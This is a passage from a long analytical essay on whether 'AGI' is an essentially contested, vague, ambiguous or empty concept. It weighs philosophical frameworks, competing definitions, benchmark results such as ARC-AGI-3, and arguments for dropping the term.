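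The founding aim of AI research may be a better candidate for the exemplar. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the ambition to build human-level AI to at least 1955, when John McCarthy and others proposed the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. An aim could serve as an exemplar even though nobody had achieved it, since Gallie's exemplar for democracy was a tradition of political aspirations, many of which had failed. The original AGI researchers saw themselves as heirs to the Dartmouth tradition, which they thought the rest of the field had abandoned for narrower problems such as chess.

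The tradition is a poor guide to what would count as success. The French Revolution abolished some privileges, and later democrats could argue about which of its acts to imitate. But AI's early successes were mostly narrow programs, from which advocates of AGI distinguished their own work. Waldron's idea of a solution-concept therefore fits AGI better. The shared problem is roughly how to make a machine whose abilities are not confined to a few tasks.

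Aguilera Briones claims that intelligence is appraisive, complex, open to revision and fought over by parties who know that they have rivals, but leaves open whether those parties share an exemplar. The argument relies only on the prediction that better evidence about what AI can do will not end the disagreement by itself. AGI seems to fit Gallie's original list only partially. Anyone who calls AGI essentially contested without qualification is using the looser version of the theory.

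### Does the competition improve anything?

Chollet's puzzles are the closest parallel to the rivalry between Gallie's fast and accurate teams. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private problems, according to Aguilera Briones, and laboratories now report their scores on later versions of the test. The puzzles gave developers who might have been content with high exam marks a reason to work on something else as well. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the same developers also made rapid progress on abilities that nobody was arguing about.

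*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is much more critical, arguing that talk of AGI has "mired" the field in controversies when it could have helped researchers converge on shared goals. Gallie would not count a failure to converge against the concept, since the teams in his sport never converge on a style and play better as a result. But he accepted that competition might do more harm than good. He imagined players and supporters who impoverished themselves by neglecting "their proper business" in pursuit of the championship. Researchers who neglect more useful problems to chase the AGI label would be in the same position.

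The competition to announce AGI is harder to defend than the competition to test for it. In September, neither Brockman nor Huang offered a test that a rival could try to pass or a definition that a critic could improve. Aguilera Briones observes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate definitions suited to their own plans. A company can win such an argument by moving the standard toward its existing product, which improves neither the product nor anyone's understanding of intelligence. The last condition therefore has some support from the rivalry among tests, but very little from the rivalry among press statements.

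### Vague, ambiguous or empty?

AGI does worst on the conditions meant to distinguish essentially contested concepts from confused ones, so the possibility that it is a confused concept deserves serious attention.

The mildest version of the argument is that AGI is vague. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress toward AGI to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that becomes more ambiguous as one gets closer. A driver leaving Chicago can say "the Bay Area" and head west. Once she reaches the outskirts, she has to decide whether she meant San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, and may wonder whether she has arrived. Toner similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". Pointing toward it was useful in the early 2000s, when it was far away, but today's best systems are inside it.

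This explanation accounts for the timing of the dispute without any theory about values. Few people argued about AGI when every machine was far from it, and many do now. But far more money is also at stake than twenty years ago, so the timing fits other explanations too.

Vagueness does not fully explain the disagreement over AGI. People also disagree about which cases are clear, as in Waldron's example of democracy in the United States, so a sharper boundary would not settle the dispute. Agüera y Arcas regards the first large language models as clear cases of general intelligence, whereas others think that much better systems clearly fall short.

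Perhaps, then, the word is ambiguous. Toner imagines a conversation among three people using the word "AGI". One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3, equipped with tools. Another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, "consciousness and all". They may believe they disagree about when AGI will arrive when they are predicting different events. This must explain much of the public argument, because so many speakers never define the word.

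Vagueness and ambiguity are both compatible with Gallie's theory, though. In a footnote, Gallie said that an essentially contested concept is liable to be ambiguous at first, because different people have different descriptions of the achievement in mind. It also remains "persistently vague", because a proper use today is no sure guide to the next proper use in a new situation. So someone who thinks that AGI is *only* vague or *only* ambiguous has to show not just that the term has unclear boundaries or multiple meanings, but that nothing worth arguing about would be left if everyone defined it clearly.

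Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the problem goes deeper than language. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she compares general intelligence with phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning released. Chemists explained fire better once they gave up the idea. People and machines have many real capabilities, but in Vallor's view no general intelligence lies behind them. She would rather ask which capabilities people and the planet need but lack.

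The history of intelligence testing gives this argument some support. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a hidden factor he called *g*. Critics reply, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount, that the pattern is compatible with many other causes. Vallor can accept the correlations without accepting that *g* explains them.

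The best reply is that AGI doesn't have to be a scientific concept. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post answering Vallor, grants most of the scientific argument but compares AGI with a word processor. Word processing isn't a single natural ability, but everybody knows roughly what a word processor is, and word processors transformed offices that had employed many typists. AGI could likewise be a product that does enough mental work for employers to stop hiring people to do it.

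This reply works for OpenAI's definition, and a similar one works for definitions that list faculties, since a list doesn't assume a hidden cause. Vallor's argument is more damaging to the inference that a machine with general intelligence must be able to do something else that nobody has tested. That inference holds only if general intelligence is a real property that explains the test results.

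### Taking the word away

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. He starts with a story by William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

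Chalmers tests for verbal disputes with what he calls the method of elimination, which bans the disputed word and its synonyms and has the parties say what they still disagree about. The dispute had some substance if they can state a disagreement that was part of the original one and isn't itself verbal, and was probably verbal if they can't. When people are arguing over what something *is*, he suggests replacing the word with two new ones, one for each party's definition, and checking whether the parties disagree about either.

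The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is a good test case. In late 2025 LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun argues that a definition limited to human abilities isn't general. Hassabis thinks this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that human brains are "in fact extremely general".

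Suppose Hassabis and LeCun could not use the terms "general intelligence" or "AGI". Let "general-1" mean able to master any task, and "general-2" mean able to master about as wide a range of tasks as people can. Hassabis's distinction suggests that he doesn't think brains are general-1. LeCun can hardly deny that people are general-2, since they are the standard for it. They might still disagree about how impressive the human range is, but their original question, whether general intelligence exists, has more or less disappeared.

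The ban also reveals that the two men agree on one point. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Someone who had followed only their argument on X might have expected them to disagree about this.

Other disagreements survive the test. The Decoder reports that by May, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, and LeCun was saying that current AI isn't intelligent. Chalmers allows the test to be repeated on any suspicious word that remains, so "intelligent" has to be removed too. The two would still disagree, roughly, about whether machines descended from today's will soon match the range of human abilities, including how children learn, and events could show that one of them is wrong.

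They also disagree about what to build. LeCun and several colleagues have proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", and The Decoder reports that they sort existing definitions by whether those definitions emphasise learning or doing. Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. More test results might change either man's mind about which goal is achievable, but could not by themselves show which is more worthwhile. This part of the exchange looks most like one of Gallie's disputes.

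So the exchange was partly verbal, partly factual and partly about values. This fits Chalmers's view that many disputes are only partly verbal. He also argues that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Agüera y Arcas and Bach might disagree about a sentence on AGI mainly because they use words differently, while two engineers at the same company might disagree about the same sentence entirely over facts. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether the dispute over AGI is verbal, because people are not all having the same dispute.

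### Negotiating over the word

A verbal dispute can still be worth having. Chalmers notes that people's lives may depend on what counts as "marriage" or "murder", or on the wording of contracts. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) explains how people can disagree sincerely even when they mean different things by a word and each says something true.

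In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, Oscar and Callie taste the same chili. Oscar says that it's spicy and Callie says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes but set different thresholds for "spicy", and each is pressing the other to adopt a threshold. The threshold matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls the chili spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people use a word in order to argue for how others should use it. They find another in a sports radio argument where nobody disputed how fast the racehorse Secretariat was, only whether he belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes.

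Much of the talk about AGI fits this pattern. Plunkett and Sundell borrow another example, in which a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in the speaker's country, and the speaker points to a man and says that he is tall. The visitor, who can already see the man's height, learns the local standard. Similarly, when Huang says "AGI has arrived" to people who have already read Astra's test results, he is inviting them to adopt a standard that the model meets, not telling them anything new about the model. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, is more open about making a choice. He says that people can call Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, an AGI if they want to, and asks what the definition is for.

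LeCun and Hassabis would probably object that they were arguing about brains and machines, not about how to use an adjective. Plunkett and Sundell answer that the subject of an argument can differ from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy, but the argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, two scientists may argue about the proper use of "general" because they disagree about which research deserves attention and money.

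Unlike the simple ambiguity theory, this account can explain why people keep arguing after someone points out that their definitions differ. It doesn't show that the argument must be endless, since Oscar and Callie can agree on a threshold or serve the hot sauce separately.

### What would happen if a machine passed every test?

If a future system passed every test of AGI proposed so far, including the coffee test, the explanations would make different predictions.

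If the term AGI is only vague, almost everyone will agree that the system qualifies, just as people parked in downtown San Francisco agree that they are in the Bay Area, even if they disagree about when they entered it. If the term is only ambiguous, people will also agree, because the system satisfies all its meanings. But the ambiguity theory also predicts that the arguments should stop as soon as the speakers label their meanings, which people can check today. In the exchange between LeCun and Hassabis, labeling the meanings resolves one disagreement but leaves at least two.

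If Vallor is right, the results will show that the system has an enormous collection of capabilities, and saying that it also has general intelligence will add nothing. Scientists should gradually find that they can describe such systems better without the term, although advertisers may keep using it.

If AGI is essentially contested, some people will say, with respectable reasons, that the tests left out what matters most. The Turing test is a small precedent. malm's *75 Years of the Turing Test* describes an event at the Royal Society in October 2025 where a panel broadly agreed that machines had probably passed the test, at least in its text-based form. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt asked what should come next, and whether new tests should measure robustness, truth and reasoning.

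That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Turing test may have been a poor measure of something everybody wanted to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify assumptions about broad ability elsewhere. It also says that failures at seemingly obvious tasks don't by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. On this view, people could keep disagreeing about a system's abilities long after it passed the tests, without disagreeing about values. Gallie's theory gains support only if critics accept that the system has the abilities and still deny that these are the right ones.

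Aguilera Briones predicts from Gallie's theory that disagreement about AGI will outlast new evidence about capabilities. Lasting disagreement would do little to confirm the theory, because one would also expect it if the word were ambiguous or empty. There is also a risk that a defender of Gallie could treat any lone dissenter as proof that the contest continues. The theory should count as wrong about AGI if the remaining critics are few and cannot explain what the tests missed.

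The negotiation theory predicts that people will argue harder over the label when a payment or a legal duty depends on it, and lose interest when nothing does. Brockman's relaxed attitude to the definition at Astra's launch, when a contract no longer depended on it, fits this prediction. But Walsh, Johnson and Halperin rejected the claim even though none of them had been a party to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. They may have cared about other consequences, such as public trust or regulation, or they may just have thought that Brockman was wrong about what intelligence is.

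## Could a better definition end the dispute?

English speakers once counted whales as fish. Zoologists found that they could say much more about animals that breathe through gills if "fish" excluded whales, so they narrowed the word's meaning, and nearly everybody eventually followed them. AI researchers could perhaps do the same for AGI. They would only need a definition useful enough for others to adopt. They could write one without discovering what people have meant by the term all along, or persuading people who value different abilities to value the same ones.

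The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this *explication*, replacing a loose concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. Aguilera Briones explains that Carnap thought the replacement should resemble the old concept and be exact, fruitful and simple. The zoologists' concept of fish resembles the old one because it still covers trout. It is fruitful because biologists can state many general facts that hold for fish and not for whales. Zoologists only need to show that their concept works better than the old one, not that it is the true concept of a fish.

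Carnap also used the example of warmth. Someone who has come in from the snow and someone who has climbed out of a hot bath may disagree about whether a room is warm, but they will read the same number off a thermometer. They may still argue about whether to turn the heating down, but they will know that they disagree about what they want, not about the room's temperature. A definition of AGI that separated factual disagreements from disagreements about what people want would be an achievement, even if people never agreed about whether AGI is worth building.

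Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, hoped for something similar in *Import AI 348* (2023). He suggested that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, one might simply point them to DeepMind's levels and move on to what to do about AGI. There is also some evidence that people with different outlooks can agree on a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) has 33 authors, including Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

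But people could settle arguments with thermometers partly because mercury, alcohol and gas thermometers nearly always rank two rooms in the same order, so it mattered little which kind became the standard. The choice of AGI test would matter just as little if all the tests gave about the same result. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that the abilities of many AI systems rise closely with the computing power used to train them. That is encouraging, but abilities can rise together without reaching the human level at the same time. A new model may beat its predecessor at both mathematics and memory and still be far better than most people at mathematics and far worse at memory.

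### How well, and at how many things?

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) splits the question of whether a system is AGI into how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the thresholds for the five performance levels above "No AI". An Emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system at least matches the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

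A system at any of these levels may be narrow or general. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was a Virtuoso narrow AI, while the leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were only Emerging AGI. The DeepMind team thought Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI". So two people can use the scale to agree on where a model stands and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

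The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale has only two categories of generality. A system that does well at half of all cognitive tasks falls somewhere between a chess program, which is narrow, and a person, who is general. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

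More seriously, Morris and colleagues described what a good set of test tasks would be like but did not supply one. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that somebody still has to decide which tasks count and how to sample them. Two evaluators could apply the scale honestly and still put the same model at different levels because one tested more mathematics and the other more office work.

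Shane Legg, who helped write *Levels of AGI*, has since used *minimal AGI* for the lower end of the range, meaning an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves *full AGI* for a system that can also match the most exceptional human thinking, such as new theories in physics. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. The two thresholds aren't quite the same, because Competent AGI is measured against the median *skilled* adult. For translating Japanese, that means a translator, while the median adult can't do the task.

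Separate names for separate bars would remove much of the confusion. Someone who thinks AGI means an artificial Einstein and someone who thinks it means an artificial office worker could both say what they expect without using the same word. But people could still disagree about whether a machine matches a typical person. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, also compare machines with ordinary people. They don't require a machine to be perfect, to know every subject or to think as people do, because nobody requires these things of people. A language model that forgets last week's conversation could meet their standard and still fail the ten-faculty standard of the DeepMind group that includes Legg. The two groups disagree about whether great strengths can make up for a serious weakness, and setting the bar at a "typical person" doesn't resolve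 that disagreement.

### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than the DeepMind team by writing down what a machine must do to match a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the group left out six physical or sensory ones and built its ten domains from the rest.

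Each domain carries 10 points, which the group divides among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and films, and 3 for recalling things exactly. An evaluator gives the system tasks of each kind and adds up the points it earns, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
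|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models on the project's website, so the 57% figure is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

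The total depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 97% if only knowledge, reading and mathematics counted, and zero if a system were scored by its weakest domain. The paper compares a mind to an engine that can do no better than its worst part, which seems to favor scoring by the weakest domain over adding up the scores. The group also warns that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall despite having something like amnesia, so it recommends publishing all ten scores.

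The weights matter less than this suggests, however. Whatever the weights, a system must earn every point that counts to score 100%. So the weights affect how close a model seems to be to AGI, but whether it is AGI depends on which abilities are on the list and how well a system must do at each.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a demanding standard. Their mathematics domain includes calculus, and their auditory domain includes rhythm and musical judgement. They say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%. The definition can still be useful, but a reader who hears that a model has fallen short of a "well-educated adult" may imagine a much lower bar.

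Another worry is that tests designed for people may measure something else in machines. A person who retells a story after a delay has remembered it, but a model may still have the story in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They refuse to count a long context window as long-term memory because, they say, it is expensive and fails for work that takes days or weeks. Someone who cares only about the finished work may reply, as Brockman did in the Stratechery interview, that it doesn't matter how the machine keeps track of things.

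*A bad definition of AGI* mocks the paper for offering a test where readers might have expected a definition. That objection isn't decisive, because a test can define a concept if it preserves enough of what people wanted from the concept. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* states the danger better, arguing that a bad measure of intelligence is worse than none. Psychologists would likewise understand happiness less well than before if they defined it as the number of times a person smiles in a day. The ten domains are much closer to intelligence than smiles are to happiness, but their use as a measure of intelligence still needs a defence, which their exactness doesn't provide.

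### Learning instead of knowing

François Chollet thinks that with enough training data, a company can make a system good at almost any known task without making it better at tasks it has not seen. So he measures learning instead of skill, and he thinks an AGI should pick up new skills at least as efficiently as a person.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces Chollet's measure to an earlier one by Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

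Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is how well the agent π does in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes that environment. The sum covers every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones. This is as exact as a definition can be, but it has not ended the argument. No program can compute K in general. Bennett also objects that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, and that a suitable choice of machine can make any agent come out as optimal. So somebody has to choose a reference machine, just as somebody has to choose the tasks for DeepMind's scale. Bennett prefers to define an AGI as a system that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, a much higher bar than minimal AGI.

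Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles put his idea into practice. Their makers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2, while members of the public averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, remained difficult for AI models for about six months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but R&D World reports that the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

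Astra needed OpenAI's own software to reach that score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this software, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting tested. In the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The scores depended far more on how the setup handled memory than on how long the model reasoned. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, but an evaluator who regards the software as part of the system has no reason to require that.

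In OpenAI's setup, Astra also used about half as many moves per level as the median person who completed it, from a group of roughly 500 members of the public. It was much less efficient in other respects. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses to play one game costs less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's best run on the whole test cost nearly $19,000. The move count also starts with the game, so it excludes everything the model learned in training. Joscha Bach could therefore accept the result and still hold to his complaint that language models must first take in the entire internet.

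When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. Toby Walsh, quoted by Information Age, said the test measures one very specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

### One model, many verdicts

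In September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the past 75 years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. For some of the oldest proposals, including Turing's imitation game, it could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores on newer tests varied widely: 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows.

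A person could reasonably conclude from these numbers that Astra is far above, near or below the human level. In a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after the release that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. The consultancy Forrester decided that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent".

It also isn't always clear which system deserves the credit. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra, though a company that sells those systems as one service might disagree.

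Even a single measure can support more than one verdict. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article about why people won't call GPT-6 AGI, Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Whether that counts as human-level depends on the job, because an employer might accept a 50% success rate from a researcher looking for new drugs but not from a payroll clerk.

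The same article argues that if Astra had crossed the threshold, the dispute would have disappeared, so the size of the dispute shows that it has not. This argument is weak because it assumes that people share a threshold and disagree only about whether Astra has reached it. If their thresholds differ, they would disagree about any model between the lowest and the highest.

Testing has narrowed the factual part of the dispute, though. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected machines to need many more moves than people to learn a new game, even one they could eventually solve. Astra's results showed that this was wrong, and the foundation said so. Sceptics can no longer say that language models are hopeless at working out unfamiliar rules. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, which attacks the claim that AGI has arrived, grants that models have correctly solved open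 problems in mathematics, but denies that success at individual tasks, however impressive, is enough to show general intelligence. Better results of the same kind will not answer that objection.

### Is moving the bar cheating?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. They say chess was thought to require intelligence only until machines could play it. Forrester makes this charge against Marcus, saying he helped write the psychometric definition and then "shifted the debate" to his ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence.

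The dates don't support the charge. By Marcus's own account, he and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, and the psychometric definition appeared in October 2025, so he can't have invented the ten tasks to escape it. Forrester could fairly ask why Marcus supports two standards that differ so much in difficulty. Marcus might answer that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI but isn't necessary for it.

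In other cases, people change their standard because they have learned something. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of inexpert judges. Someone who had believed in the test could reasonably lose confidence in it after that, just as a teacher would change an exam after discovering that students could pass it by copying. The teacher's earlier confidence in the exam would not show that those students had mastered the subject.

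A critic who proposes a harder test of AGI should at least be able to explain what the old one missed without mentioning that a machine has just passed it. ARC Prize did better than that by stating the limits of its test in advance. But for its next test, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI. The earlier tests relied on tasks that ordinary people could do and machines could not, and most ordinary people could not improve an AI system either. A test that the average adult would fail is no longer a test of AGI but of something else, perhaps full AGI or superintelligence.

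The bar for AGI has also dropped. Huang's test of building a billion-dollar company did not require the company to last, and people have quietly removed physical tasks from many definitions. Companies have an obvious interest in a lower bar. People rarely call this moving the goalposts, but it deserves the same scrutiny as raising the bar.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to make both kinds of evasion harder. A judge sets tasks that neither the machine nor the human it competes with has seen before. Developers can't train a model for tasks they don't know about, and if the judge sets absurdly hard tasks, the human will fail them too. But a judge who thinks AGI is mainly about office work will still choose different tasks from one who thinks it is mainly about learning.

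### Judging the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones tries to compare the definitions without picking a winner. He supposes that a public body needs a definition to decide whether a system is AGI. He then scores a prominent example of each kind of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether the definition supplies a test that competent people could agree on, requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a comparable meaning over time.

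| Kind of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric (ten domains) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

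No definition scores high on every criterion. Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences he wants people to argue about.

He also applies the definitions to a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the definition in the table's top row supports the claim, and only if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. The psychometric definition also uses a well-educated adult but rejects the claim, because it requires the machine to match that person in every domain. Mentioning the well-educated adult can therefore make an easy comparison sound demanding.

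Separately from the scores, he conducts what he calls a governance audit, recording who wrote a definition, who gains from its verdicts, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. For Levels of AGI, he notes that DeepMind wrote and published the scale, and that the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to the company. He does not take this as evidence that the scale is wrong. A factory could write an excellent safety standard for its own machines, but the public would still want someone else to inspect them.

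Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself, and he says nobody has yet checked whether independent evaluators would reach similar results. He also used evidence from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have made out of date. For example, his finding that the ARC-AGI tests did not support the claim that AGI had arrived rests on scores from ARC-AGI-2.

Later events also cast doubt on the high mark he gave skill acquisition for having a clear test. When Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the people who run the test declined to call it AGI. They were right to be cautious, but it means no score on their test would settle the matter. A public body that had adopted their definition would have had an excellent measurement but still couldn't have said whether Astra was AGI.

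The framework's most useful feature may be that the choice of definition depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones scored the definitions for a body that has to issue public verdicts, and he accepts that other users would have different needs. Forecasters would favor a definition tied to trends they can measure. People who want an early warning of danger should accept some false alarms, whereas a body that issues verdicts should not. Researchers who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. Carnap's method could work for each of these groups but give each a different definition of AGI.

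## Should the term be dropped?

If forecasters, safety testers and researchers each need a different definition of AGI, they might do better to use different words. Some critics would drop "AGI" altogether, and others would keep it for fewer purposes.

The most detailed criticism is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by 16 researchers. They want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of the whole field, though they don't ask people to stop using the term. They think treating it as the goal worsens six problems, which they call traps.

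One trap is the *illusion of consensus*. "AGI" sounds familiar, so people assume that they share a goal when they don't. Journalists and companies often repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition those claims rely on. A related trap is *generality debt*, putting off decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will be general. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. The group lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, and coping with data unlike the training data. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but nobody can list those conditions for a system meant to act in any environment.

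Vague goals also *supercharge bad science* by making claims hard to refute. For example, some researchers took a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this ability resembled human imagination. Other researchers *presume value-neutrality*, treating a choice about what matters as a technical one. The group puts Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence in this category. The mathematics is exact, but defining "intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals in many environments is still a choice about what matters.

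In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merit. The paper's examples include OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work and the race for top benchmark scores. The group is somewhat sceptical even of Chollet's puzzles, since media attention turns them into another race. The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is leaving out people who should help choose the goals. Companies say AGI will replace experts in many fields, and journalists often repeat this without asking any of those experts.

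These are real problems, but the paper doesn't show that the word "AGI" makes them much worse. One of its examples of exclusion is facial recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, which is a failure of narrow AI. Researchers would probably chase benchmark scores whatever they called their goal. Showing that the word does extra harm would require comparing research framed around AGI with similar research that isn't, which the paper doesn't do.

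The goal lottery argument can also support pursuing AGI. The group points out that the field neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while industry bet on expert systems. AGI was once unfashionable too. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Dropping the goal for that reason might have repeated the mistake made with deep learning.

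The north-star paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals in much more detail, because developers can otherwise exploit the gap between what they mean and what the public thinks they mean. The field should pursue many goals and divide computing power more evenly among them. Users, experts from other disciplines, people who label training data and people affected by the technology should help set the goals.

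The group admits that it can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. But it argues that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also thinks that "intelligence" and "generality" raise hopes too high for careful wording to contain. If the field must have one overall goal, the group suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. Hardly anyone would object to that, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as about intelligence.

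### Who gains from the word?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are harsher. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the vagueness of "AGI" benefits the people raising money to build it. A company can attract billions in private and public money by promising AGI, and nobody can hold it to a promise with no definite content. People can also use the promise to excuse present harms. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt's view that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They think such promises also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

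This is a good reason to distrust people who promise AGI, but a weaker reason to drop the word. Some of Hanna and Bender's examples involve plain "AI", such as the California governor's suggestion that it could solve traffic problems and homelessness. They also say that "AI" used to inspire the awe that "AGI" does now, until marketers overused it. If critics retired "AGI", companies would presumably make the same promises with another word.

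### Is AGI a milestone?

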